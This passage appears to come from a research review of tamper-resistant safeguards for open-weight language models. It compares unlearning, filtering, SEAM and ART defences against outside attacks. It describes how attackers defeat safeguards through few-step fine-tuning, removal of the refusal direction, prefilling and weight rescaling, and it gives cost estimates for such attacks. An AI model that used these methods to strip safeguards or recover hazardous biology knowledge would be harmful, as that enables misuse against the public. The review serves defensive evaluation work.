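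Korean and multiplication are also unusually easy to separate from the knowledge the model should keep. Hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology, so a teacher model that still answers ordinary biology questions well may pass on more hazardous knowledge than its developers intend.

The results on hazardous knowledge were much less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model with about two billion parameters, and attacked the resulting model in seven ways. It resisted relearning better than models treated with unlearning alone, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average. They acknowledge that other methods offered a similar trade-off between safety and general ability.

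They blame the shortage of training data. Gemma-2-2B had learned from two trillion tokens, and they could repair it with only 300 million, or 0.015% of that number. With so little data, they had to keep α at 0.25, which lowered MMLU accuracy from 55% to 49%. Accuracy fell to 37% at 0.35 and to 25%, no better than guessing, at 0.6, the value that had worked well for the small models. The small language model had needed about 35% of its pretraining data to recover from that much damage. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used.

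The Gemma experiment also set β to zero, so it added no noise. It damaged the model only by multiplying every weight by 0.75, which anyone could reverse by dividing by 0.75, so any removal must have happened during the short repair that followed. The experiment is therefore a weak test of the main idea that a new network never receives the hidden knowledge.

Lee and colleagues compared UNDO with several methods, including sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights at which small changes make little difference. That method lost much of its effect under longer attacks, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) likewise finds that it helps only slightly and inconsistently. There seems to be no published outside test of UNDO itself. A convincing test would need a model of useful size that its developers had distilled into a fresh or heavily damaged network, and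 a comparison model that had never seen the hazardous material.

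## Have the defences released after TAR lasted longer?

Most defences released after TAR have not lasted longer. Since early 2025, several groups have each attacked many defended models, and nearly every model that still worked well lost its protection. TAR resisted better than most, but the TAR models in these tests had lost much of their general ability. The most promising results come from models trained without the hazardous material, but their developers ran those tests themselves.

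### Sixteen steps of fine-tuning

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including RMU, RepNoise and TAR. They saved eight versions from each method's training run and added a TAR model its developers had published, for a total of 65 models. They attacked each model in eleven ways, five through the prompt and six by changing the weights or activations.

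They rated each version on both unlearning and general ability, using the formula

[(W − W′) − (U − U′)] / (W − 0.25)

where W and W′ are the WMDP biosecurity scores before and after unlearning, and U and U′ are the matching scores for general ability. Half of the ability score comes from the conversation test MT-Bench and the rest from two multiple-choice tests. A rating of 1 means that the model can only guess on WMDP and has lost nothing else. TAR lowered the WMDP score by 0.42 but general ability by 0.38, so its rating was only 0.09.

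The table shows the best-rated version from each method. WMDP scores are in percent, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10.

| Method | WMDP before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | MT-Bench before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 1.3 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 7.1 |
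| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 | 7.6 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 | 7.8 |

Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs a model's activations to provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. Representation rerouting, also known as circuit breaking, pushes the activations on hazardous text until they are at right angles to the original ones. It had the best rating, 0.96, and would have looked almost perfect in tests that used only prompts, but tampering raised its score by 40 points.

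All the fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. This is further evidence that unlearning had left the knowledge in the weights.

TAR was the exception. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than ten points, according to the paper's text, though the largest rise in the table is eight. Che and colleagues call this resistance unremarkable because the model could barely hold a conversation. Its MT-Bench score was 1.2, far below the 5.3 that Qi and colleagues measured for TAR's October checkpoint, so the version tested may have been unusually damaged. In any case, sixteen steps of fine-tuning are too few to test a claim about resistance to hundreds of steps.

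Che and colleagues trained 64 of the 65 models themselves, with only 1,600 short passages from the forget set. A developer might have built a stronger defence with the same method by using more data and care. But Che and colleagues also attacked nine refusal models that others had published, eight of which had extra training to refuse robustly. These included released versions of TAR, LAT and representation rerouting, and all of them were vulnerable to tampering.

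### What longer searches found

Hossain and colleagues searched much harder for attacks on refusal. They ran nine kinds of attack, with 40 trials each, on 21 models of up to eight billion parameters. Every model reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1 under the most effective attack that kept its loss of ability within their limit.

Five of the 21 were published defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the worst attack, the undefended model scored 0.88 and the version defended with contrastive representation learning (CRL), an extension of representation rerouting, scored 0.87. CRL helped somewhat against harmless fine-tuning, after which the defended model averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, so it might benefit honest users. LAT, representation rerouting and ReFAT, which simulates the removal of refusals during training, did little to reduce harmful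 answers after tampering.

TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues measure an attack's damage from the defended model's own starting point, so an attack on TAR could count as successful even if the resulting model was very poor. This makes TAR's StrongREJECT score harder to compare with the others.

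They also trained seven defences themselves on each of three base models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) had average scores after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, lowered MMLU-Pro scores on the Llama models from 38–46% to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing, since most questions have ten options. Even so, their average score after malicious attacks was at least 0.70. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one base model and had no effect on the other two.

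Several of these defences were meant for a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. With its settings tuned against this attack, Booster lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full LoRA attack, every version they tried scored at least 0.82. The developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce the 2% limit, though a company that sells fine-tuning might be able to.

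*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) looked at hazardous knowledge instead of refusal. It fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps. At each point it multiplied safety (one minus the WMDP biosecurity score) by average accuracy on three general tests, and it combined these products over the whole run. A defence that collapses at step 50 therefore scores worse than one that lasts until step 400, even if both end up in the same state.

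LAT scored 0.321 and representation rerouting 0.297, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama model. TAR came last of the eleven with 0.145 (0.161 in the paper's text). The difference between LAT and the undefended model is too small to mean much, because each test had only 100 questions and the undefended model was the slightly newer Llama 3.1.

TAR's safety score averaged 0.917 over the run, which implies a WMDP accuracy of 8.3%, far below what guessing yields. The TAR model must often have failed to give any recognisable answer, and its general accuracy of 14.4% also suggests this. So the result confirms that the model was badly damaged, but it doesn't show how much hazardous knowledge was left.

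Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no tampering defence, had the highest score, 0.358. This is partly due to a flaw in the measure, which also gives higher scores to models that knew little about biosecurity to begin with. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that the score may also be due to Phi-3-Mini's training data, much of which is synthetic.

### Leaving the hazardous text out

All the defences above start from a model that has already learned the hazardous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed that material from the training data and trained new models from scratch, so an attacker should have no hidden knowledge to recover.

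Their filter first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 papers in the WMDP biosecurity forget set. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage. A document with at least two listed terms can then go to a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled texts to distinguish documents about the hazardous subject from those that only mention, say, a pathogen. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

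O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, in a long main phase and a short final phase with more specialised data. The "strong" filter used only the blocklist and dropped every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the main data and 9.4% of the final data. The "weak" filter treated the main data the same way, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that the classifier labelled harmless, and removed 5.0% of the data. Both filters remove a good deal of harmless biology, but the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They published the filtered models and the unfiltered one, along with versions that also had circuit breaking.

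They also found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biosecurity questions, so a model can score well above the 25% expected from guessing without knowing any biology. They dropped every question that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a second test of 1,076 questions, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The same weakness affects most of the WMDP scores in earlier studies. It could explain part of a recovered score of 45%, but is unlikely to explain one above 60%.

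For the main attack, they fine-tuned the models on the WMDP forget set for two passes, or 305 million tokens. Each step used 16 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, so the number of steps should be about

305,000,000 / (16 × 2,048) ≈ 9,300

which is close to the 10,000 they report. They ran this attack four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA, and each run took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors. The filtered models resisted better than those defended with circuit breaking alone, by more than a factor of ten according to O'Brien and colleagues. Circuit breaking did better only in a multiple-choice test where the attacker altered the model's activations.

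The same training on ordinary Wikipedia text may be more informative, because it quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biosecurity scores unchanged. Harmless text had brought back most of what RMU suppressed, so the unchanged scores are good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

These tests were long but not very varied. All four main runs used the same learning rate and batch size, and the paper reports their average instead of the worst result. Qi and colleagues broke TAR by changing such details. These details probably matter less for a filtered model, because it has no hidden knowledge for a lucky run to uncover, but an attacker might still find settings or data that teach the subject faster. O'Brien and colleagues also write that their attacks used more examples in total than those in the earlier studies they compared, including TAR's. That is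 true of TAR's revised tests, but the longest attacks in its first version used 320,000 examples, about twice as many as O'Brien and colleagues used.

Hossain and colleagues studied only refusal, so they did not test filtering. The evidence for filtering described here therefore comes from the people who built the filtered models, as the evidence for RepNoise and TAR did before outsiders attacked them.

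### What filtering cannot do

A filtered model can still use hazardous text included in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but none of their models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

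They point out that a person who can find the right passage could just read it, so the model may add little. This is a fair reply when one abstract answers the question, but a weaker one when the task requires knowing what to look for and combining many sources. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model that lacks information about a subject is worse at searching for it than one that has it.

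How well filtering works also seems to depend on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it can keep out knowledge of a whole technical field, but that it doesn't make models durably less toxic or more inclined to refuse. They add that it has failed for some narrower scientific topics, and cite a test in which a version of filtering didn't work for OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is also unclear how much more a developer would have to filter for a larger model that learns more from each document. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once their unfiltered model reached about 50% on WMDP biosecurity, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 70%.

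Adding rewritten biology papers full of false statements to the final training data didn't clearly strengthen the defence, and fine-tuning on these papers often raised the biosecurity scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the vocabulary to pick up cues in the questions.

### A model built to fail under attack

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), takes a different approach. It allows harmful fine-tuning to proceed but tries to make it ruin the model. Let g_h be the gradient of the model's prediction error on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of its error on harmless ones. An attacker who takes a small step with learning rate η to learn the harmful answers changes the error on harmless text by about

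−η g_h · g_b

In an ordinary model the two gradients may be largely unrelated, or may even point the same way. SEAM trains the model to minimise their cosine. When they point in opposite directions, the product g_h · g_b is negative, so the change is positive, and every step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. Two other terms in the training objective raise the error on harmful answers and keep the model fluent at refusing.

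The trap depends on the attacker following the harmful gradient, so Kuo and colleagues tried two attacks that compute no gradient. In abliteration, the attacker finds the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and removes it from the weights, much as Łucki and colleagues removed RMU's noise from the activations. In prefilling, the attacker starts the model's reply with a few cooperative words and lets the model continue. Prefilling alone raised success rates on their largest models by about ten points at most.

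Abliteration worked far better. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer from versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 settings for each model and counted a prompt as successful if any setting produced a harmful answer. The last column uses only the setting that did best on a separate set of prompts.

| Prompts | Defence | No attack | Any of 96 settings | One chosen setting |
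|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 73 | 58 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 26 | 6 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 96 | 84 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 68 | 30 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 93 | 8 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 77 | 40 |

Without added defence, the model reached 85% to 97% with the same 96 settings, so SEAM gave little protection. Its low HarmBench figure for one setting seems to reflect a poor choice of setting, because five chosen settings already gave 90%. The attacked SEAM model kept nearly all of its ability, scoring 61.5% on MMLU against 63.0% before the attack. As the design would suggest, an attack without harmful fine-tuning did not trigger the collapse.

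The evidence against TAR is weaker. Counting the best of 96 attempts gives the program that judges the answers 96 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly called a harmless answer harmful 1% of the time, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false success per prompt would be

1 − 0.99⁹⁶ ≈ 0.62

The real errors are surely not independent, but a high figure in that column could still include many false successes. TAR's rate on BeaverTails was 6% with one chosen setting and 5% with no attack. The paper's TAR figures are also inconsistent, since another table gives 62% for AdvBench and 33% for HarmBench under the full search.

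Kuo and colleagues also fine-tuned the defended models. Harmful prompts then succeeded 73.4% of the time with SEAM and 76.6% with no added defence, so SEAM barely weakened the attack it was designed to stop. SEAM is meant to destroy the model's general ability, so a full test would also have to measure that ability after fine-tuning. But a model that gives recognisably harmful answers to nearly three-quarters of the prompts has not collapsed in a way that would stop the attacker. TAR lowered the success rate to 50.4%, but the TAR model's MMLU score before any attack was only 47.4%, against 68.0% for the undefended model.

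They trained both defences themselves and used TAR's dataset for SEAM, so SEAM's developers could reasonably object that a model trained their way might hold up better. One could also dispute whether an attack that involves no fine-tuning can refute a claim about fine-tuning.

### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) as a remedy, borrowing TAR's main idea. At each update, ART removes the refusal direction from the model, choosing the layer where this makes harmful answers most likely. It then computes a change to the altered model's weights that would make those answers less likely, and applies it to the original weights.

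On Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. When added to a model that already had TAR, it lowered the rate from 76% to 55%. ART also raised the undefended model's refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. On the larger Llama model, ART alone lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99% to 65% and did nothing against fine-tuning. TAR and ART together were the best combination found, with attack success rates of 67% for abliteration and 43% for fine-tuning.

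Those rates are still high, and the test attack was the same kind that ART simulates in training. TAR had also done best against the attacks it was trained on, so ART would probably do worse against other kinds of attack. Kuo and colleagues call ART an initial step and conclude that a robust defence would have to eliminate the harmful knowledge.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, another study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, suggests that the weakness is not limited to their SEAM models. It covers three open-weight models: Qwen3.5-9B; SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers built safety into its pretraining; and a small Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. The attackers either combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling or removed the refusal direction, and the abstract reports substantial increases in harmful answers. SafeLM's failure fits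 Casper and colleagues' view that changing the pretraining data works better for keeping technical knowledge out of a model than for making it refuse.

### How large is the gap between claims and tests?

Casper and colleagues' estimate of several hundred steps applies to the most resistant defences that outsiders had tested. They write that the best ordinary safety training and unlearning had consistently failed within dozens of steps. The table lists developers' claims beside other groups' results.

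| Defence | Longest attack its developers said it resisted | Results from other groups |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | No claim about fine-tuning | Published model: 94% of the lost score back after 15 steps on five texts |
| RepNoise | 10,000 harmful examples | Published model: failed in some runs of the same attack, and after about 50 steps on 100 harmless examples |
| TAR, 2024 claim | 5,000 steps, or 320,000 examples | Published model: failed in some runs of 1,000 steps, or 32,000 to 64,000 examples |
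| TAR, revised claim | 500 steps, or 16,000 to 64,000 examples | Version on a newer Llama model: failed after 66 to 126 steps at four of five learning rates |
| Filtered training data | About 10,000 steps, or 150,000 sequences | Not covered in the multi-model tests above |

Part of the gap arises because developers report the longest attack that failed, while outside testers look for the shortest attack that works. Both results can be accurate, but attackers can choose which attack to use, so the outside figure is the better guide to how much work a safeguard adds.

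The 2026 results give no reason to raise the estimate of several hundred steps for defences that developers add to a finished model. The estimate looks too high for models that keep most of their general ability. Every defence Che and colleagues tested that preserved this ability failed within 16 steps. TAR lasted longer, but the TAR model was badly damaged in all of these comparisons. Filtering could raise the estimate to thousands of steps, at least for biology, if the published models resist outside attackers as well as they resisted attacks by their own developers.

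## Does an attack outside the stated limits count as a break?

An attack outside the stated limits doesn't disprove the developer's claim, but it can still show that the model is unsafe. If a developer claims that a safeguard withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning and someone removes it in 600, the claim is still true, but people can now get what the safeguard was supposed to withhold. Researchers use the word "break" both for disproving a claim and for defeating a safeguard, which accounts for some of their disagreement about whether a defence has held.

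### Sorting the known failures

An attack may stay within the developers' stated limits, go slightly beyond them with more steps or a higher learning rate, or use a method the developers made no claims about.

| Defence | Successful attack | Developers' limits | Where the attack falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | The developers' own attack, with the examples in a new order | 10,000 harmful examples | Inside |
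| TAR, 2024 claim | The developers' own 1,000-step attacks, with new seeds | 5,000 steps | Inside |
| SEAM | Harmful fine-tuning of a retrained copy | Harmful fine-tuning | Inside |
| TAR, revised claim | 1,000 steps with a longer warm-up | 500 steps | Just outside |
| RepNoise | A learning rate about four times higher | Three lower rates, used in the main tests | Just outside |
| RMU | Fine-tuning on five texts | No claim about fine-tuning | Another method |
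| SEAM | Removing the refusal direction | Harmful fine-tuning | Another method |
| TAR | Removing the refusal direction | Any change to the weights within a computing limit | Disputed |
| Filtered training data | Rescaling the weights before fine-tuning | 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens | Disputed |

Some of these limits are unstated and appear only in the choice of tests. Qi and colleagues point out that RepNoise's developers never included a range of learning rates in their threat model, although they warned that high rates break the defence. Unstated limits like this can lead to disputes over whether an attack counts as a break, because the developer can cite the tests while the attacker cites the broader claim.

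LoRA attacks are hard to classify for a similar reason. TAR's developers reported that LoRA succeeded against their defense but did not exclude it from their headline claim. Qi and colleagues ask developers to state which tools are in scope.

The dispute over removing the refusal direction is about the wording of the threat model. Kuo and colleagues argue that this attack lies within the open-weight threat model. Their argument is reasonable for TAR, whose developers assumed an attacker who can change the weights freely within a computing limit, because this edit needs very little computing. But TAR's developers tested only fine-tuning attacks, and Qi and colleagues read TAR's threat model as covering only those.

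### An outside test of the filtered models

The last row of the table comes from an outside test of the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the published filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP biosecurity questions for 293 steps. In some runs they first rescaled pairs of weight matrices so that the changes cancelled out, which kept the model's output the same but changed how each fine-tuning step affected it. The rescaling takes one pass through those weights and requires no data.

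The table gives accuracy after the attack, in percent, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Questions used for training | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered | 68.9 | 60.0 |

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance once one allows for rescaling. The held-out scores don't fully support this, because rescaling still left the filtered model 6.0 points behind, down from 14.7. In this comparison, rescaling helped the attacker only on the filtered model. The scores may also reflect something other than biology, since a model trained on these questions could learn to choose the longest answer, which is enough to score 46%.

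This attack used far fewer steps than the limit of 10,000. But O'Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned on scientific papers, not test questions, and had not rescaled the weights. Whether their claim covers this attack depends on whether "10,000 steps" meant steps of any kind or only the kind they tried.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues offer a definition that would avoid this ambiguity. They describe an attack A by the weights it trains, its optimiser, its rule for the size of each step and its way of drawing examples. Its hitting time is the first step at which the model's expected error on the attacker's data falls to a chosen level ε:

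τ(θ; A) = min { t : E[L(θ_t)] ≤ ε }

Here θ stands for the released weights and θ_t for the weights after t steps. A developer who claims that a model resists B steps of any attack in a set 𝒜 is then claiming that

B ≤ min over A in 𝒜 of τ(θ; A)

A single fast attack refutes the claim, but only if it belongs to the stated set. The definition counts only fine-tuning steps, so a developer who makes a claim about the total effort an attack requires must also include preparation such as rescaling.

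Which attacks are allowed matters even if the hazardous information is completely gone from the model. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues construct a simplified model whose internal representation contains no information about the forbidden answers, but that learns them in a single step. Removing information therefore can't by itself guarantee slow relearning.

### The comparison with burglary ratings

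Qi and colleagues defend limited claims by comparing them to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A burglar with better tools or more time may get in, but that doesn't make the rating false. Because the owner knows the safe's limits, they can arrange for a guard to pass every ten minutes.

If attacks had no limits, no claim that an open-weight model is protected could hold, because enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard. Developers would learn nothing from a test, since they would know the result in advance. Limited protection may also be useful. Qi and colleagues give the example of a safeguard that survives harmless fine-tuning. Such a safeguard would help honest users even if a determined attacker could remove it.

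Some exclusions are hard to object to because no change to the released weights could stop the excluded attackers. For example, *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which concerns protecting people's pictures from open-weight image generators, leaves out attackers who train a replacement model from scratch on the protected model's outputs.

The main objection to the limits is that a real attacker isn't bound by any budget. A safe that resists attack for fifteen minutes is useful because somebody may interrupt the burglar, but nobody will interrupt someone fine-tuning a downloaded model. That person can also wait for a better method, and the developer can't recall the weights when one appears.

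A burglar also has to open each safe separately, whereas an attacker who succeeds once can use the altered model indefinitely and share copies. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* describes a similar difference between two attacks on its own defence. An attacker who cleans the protection off pictures must process each one, losing some quality each time, while an attacker who fine-tunes the model needs to do so only once and can then use it on any number of pictures.

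Stated limits can still be useful despite these objections, which suggest judging a limit by how hard it is for an attacker to exceed. A claim that a defense holds only below a certain learning rate may be true, but such a defense protects against almost nobody, because an attacker can raise the rate by changing one number. A failure just above that rate is therefore nearly as serious as one below it. A limit on computing is more meaningful, provided it is high enough to put attackers off.

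### How an average can hide a break

Suppose a developer runs 28 attacks on a defended model. After 26 of them, the model scores 25% on a hazardous-knowledge test, which is what guessing yields. After the other two, it scores 60%. The average is

(26 × 25 + 2 × 60) / 28 = 27.5%

The worst case is 60%, and an attacker who knows which two attacks work will get that result every time. A reader who sees only the average will think the defence held almost perfectly. The developer could also lower that average to 26.25%, without improving the model, by adding another 28 failed attacks.

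TAR's 2024 biosecurity evaluation used 28 attacks. Twenty were variants of fine-tuning on one collection of biology passages, including the two successful LoRA attacks, and the other eight used three other datasets. The main table reported the mean over all 28, so the two LoRA attacks, which were the most effective, together counted for one-fourteenth of the result.

Qi and colleagues object that an average should at least account for such clusters of similar attacks. In the invented example, if only the two successful attacks used LoRA, giving equal weight to LoRA and full fine-tuning would raise the average from 27.5% to 42.5%. Neither weighting is obviously right, because nobody knows how often attackers would choose each method. The worst case doesn't depend on the weighting, though it does depend on how hard the testers searched.

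In Kuo and colleagues' tests of SEAM on the BeaverTails prompts, removing the refusal direction succeeded 4% of the time with a setting picked at random and 58% with one well-chosen setting, compared with 2% for no attack. A developer who averaged over all 96 settings could truthfully report that the attack barely works.

Qi and colleagues distinguish a safety problem, in which ordinary users might remove a safeguard by accident, from a security problem, in which somebody is trying to remove it. The average is the better figure for the safety problem, where the concern is how often a typical fine-tuning run does damage. But the runs in the average should resemble what users actually do, and few users would fine-tune 20 times on the same biology passages.

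### What should a budget be counted in?

Most developers count training steps, but steps differ in batch size, and an example can be a sentence or several pages. Counting tokens avoids both problems, but it doesn't specify what the attacker has to achieve, which can matter far more than the unit.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models without medical documents and counted the tokens of medical text needed to undo the filtering. Their model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had reported that filtering resisted 300 million. The two groups filtered different subjects from models of different sizes, and they also used different criteria for when the filtering had been undone. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when the filtered model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, which requires much less than answering specialised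 questions. O'Brien and colleagues warn that attack settings are hard to compare between papers.

The dollar cost of an attack is closer to what an attacker cares about than the number of steps. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may cost tens of dollars, which works out to roughly one cent per step. At that price, TAR's revised limit of 500 steps would cost about $5, its original limit of 5,000 steps about $50, and the 10,000 steps of the filtering experiments about $100. The last figure is plausible, since each of those runs took 17 hours on two processors, which would cost $102 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour per processor.

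One run may not be enough. If a run costs c dollars and succeeds with probability p, an attacker who keeps trying new seeds will spend on average

c / p

A $10 attack that works 30% of the time costs about $33 per success on average. Searching for good settings would add $200 if it took forty trials of 500 steps each, at a cent per step.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) already rates safeguards against jailbreak prompts by estimating what an attacker would spend to find one reusable prompt that works across a whole area of harm. It calls a safeguard weak below $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000, and strong above that. Tampering with weights is a different kind of attack, so these bands may not transfer directly, but every figure in the last two paragraphs would fall in the weak band.

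The leaderboard gives separate cost estimates for a careful attacker, who screens candidates cheaply before testing them in full, and one who runs the full test on every candidate. The price therefore depends on the attacker's skill. It also needs a date, because computing gets cheaper. If computing prices halved every two years, a safeguard that costs $1,000 to remove today would cost $250 to remove in four years.

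Dollar figures can also put an impressive ratio in perspective. Besides filtering out medical documents, Glarou and Jaggi periodically trained their models to predict some of those documents badly. Undoing this in the largest model took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the attack needs

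6 × (1.03 × 10⁹) × (2.09 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶

operations. A processor that manages 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about two minutes, compared with six seconds for filtering alone. The method may still be a real advance, especially if the ratio keeps growing in larger models, but at this size it would deter nobody.

Of the resources an attack needs, expertise is the hardest to measure. The TL-15 rating assumes an expert attacker, whereas a limit of 500 steps doesn't specify how much the attacker knows. It took specialists to find that a harmless rescaling speeds up an attack, but now that they have published it, others can copy it with little effort. A safeguard that relies on attackers not knowing a trick loses its strength when someone publishes the trick, so expertise is a poor basis for a lasting claim.

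### From small models to large ones

Nearly all the attacks in the literature are on models with eight billion parameters or fewer, so the dollar figures above don't apply directly to the much larger open-weight models that are available. Each step on a model with ten times as many parameters takes roughly ten times as much computation, so a $100 attack would cost about $1,000 if the number of steps stayed the same.

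The number of steps may change too. Glarou and Jaggi measured this at four sizes. The table shows how many million tokens an attacker needed to match the unfiltered model on medical text. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the filtered models. DETER is their combination of filtering and periodic suppression.

| Parameters | Filtering | Filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
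| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For filtering and RMU, the number of tokens an attack needed stayed about the same or fell slightly as the models grew, so the compute needed rose somewhat more slowly than model size. For DETER, the number of tokens rose more than fivefold. The DETER result is encouraging, and the test was closer to a worst case than most developers' tests, because Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that worked fastest against each model. But they attacked only their own models, and they used a weaker suppression setting at the largest size, so the trend doesn't come from one fixed method.

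The comparison looks less favourable when the attacks are measured against the compute needed to train an unprotected model, which is the most that any safeguard could make an attacker use. Glarou and Jaggi used about 20 training tokens per parameter, so their largest model was trained on about nine times as many tokens as their smallest. Between the smallest and largest models, the attack on filtering fell from about 0.006% of the training tokens to 0.0005%, and the attack on DETER fell from 0.017% to 0.010%, so even with DETER, the tokens needed for the attack grew more slowly than the tokens used for training.

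Attacks that don't use fine-tuning may also work better on larger models. When Kuo and colleagues removed the refusal direction from SEAM models, harmful prompts succeeded 38% of the time at one billion parameters, 41% at three billion and 73% at eight billion. Part of the increase may come from the test, because larger models have more layers, which gave the attack more settings to try.

A break on a small model is therefore better evidence about how a defence fails than about how much effort the attack would take on a larger model. If harmless text brings back knowledge that a method was supposed to remove, the method probably hides knowledge in larger models too, rather than removing it, because developers would apply the same training to them. The effort has to be measured again at each size. A defence that holds on a small model is even weaker evidence about larger models, since a larger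 model might work out missing facts from related ones that the small model never learned.

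## Has releasing defended weights become an expected practice?

Researchers who build defences for language models often publish the defended weights, but this seems to be a custom rather than a requirement. Asking outsiders to attack a defence before publishing it would be a stricter practice, but the best-known outside tests all came after publication. Companies are further behind than researchers. In late 2025, ten leading developers of open-weight language models reported no tamper-resistant training, although one of them, OpenAI, had tested how dangerous its model could become without its safeguards.

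### Which defences came with weights

The table lists defences for language models that later papers attacked, and shows whose weights the testers used.

| Defence | Later test | Weights the testers used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | Łucki and colleagues, 2024 | Developers' |
| RepNoise | Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Developers' |
| TAR | Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Developers' |
| Representation rerouting, LAT, CRL, ReFAT | Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | Developers' |
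| Filtered training data | Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026 | Developers' |
| Booster, CTRL, RSN-Tune, SDD, T-Vaccine | Hossain and colleagues, 2026 | Testers' own |
| SEAM | Kuo and colleagues, 2026 | Testers' own |

Testers had the developers' weights for eight of these fourteen defences. That share probably overstates how common release is, because researchers have proposed dozens of defences and testers are more likely to pick ones they can download. But testers may retrain a defence even when its weights are available, such as to put every method on the same base model, so the last two rows don't show that the developers withheld their weights.

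Some releases are partial, like TAR's, which left out the chemical security and cybersecurity models. O'Brien and colleagues' release was the most useful of the group because it included an unfiltered model trained the same way, so outsiders could run the same attack on both models and see how much difference the filtering made.

Rebuilding a defence causes problems that published weights would avoid. Hossain and colleagues trained SDD at 40 times the learning rate in its paper, because the paper's rate gave little protection. They cut CTRL's training from 50 passes through the data to 5, because 50 made the model forget too much. They found no evidence that RSN-Tune protected a model against harmless fine-tuning, with either their own code or its developers' code. After one attack, their copy of T-Vaccine gave harmful answers 7% of the time, compared with the 15% its developers had reported.

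They also found that the version of TAR in T-Vaccine's code differs greatly from the original. Each simulated attack lasts one step instead of 64 and uses a different optimiser. Anyone who tested that version as TAR would be testing a much weaker defence. Results on a rebuilt defence can therefore understate or overstate how strong the original is, and its developers can reasonably dispute them.

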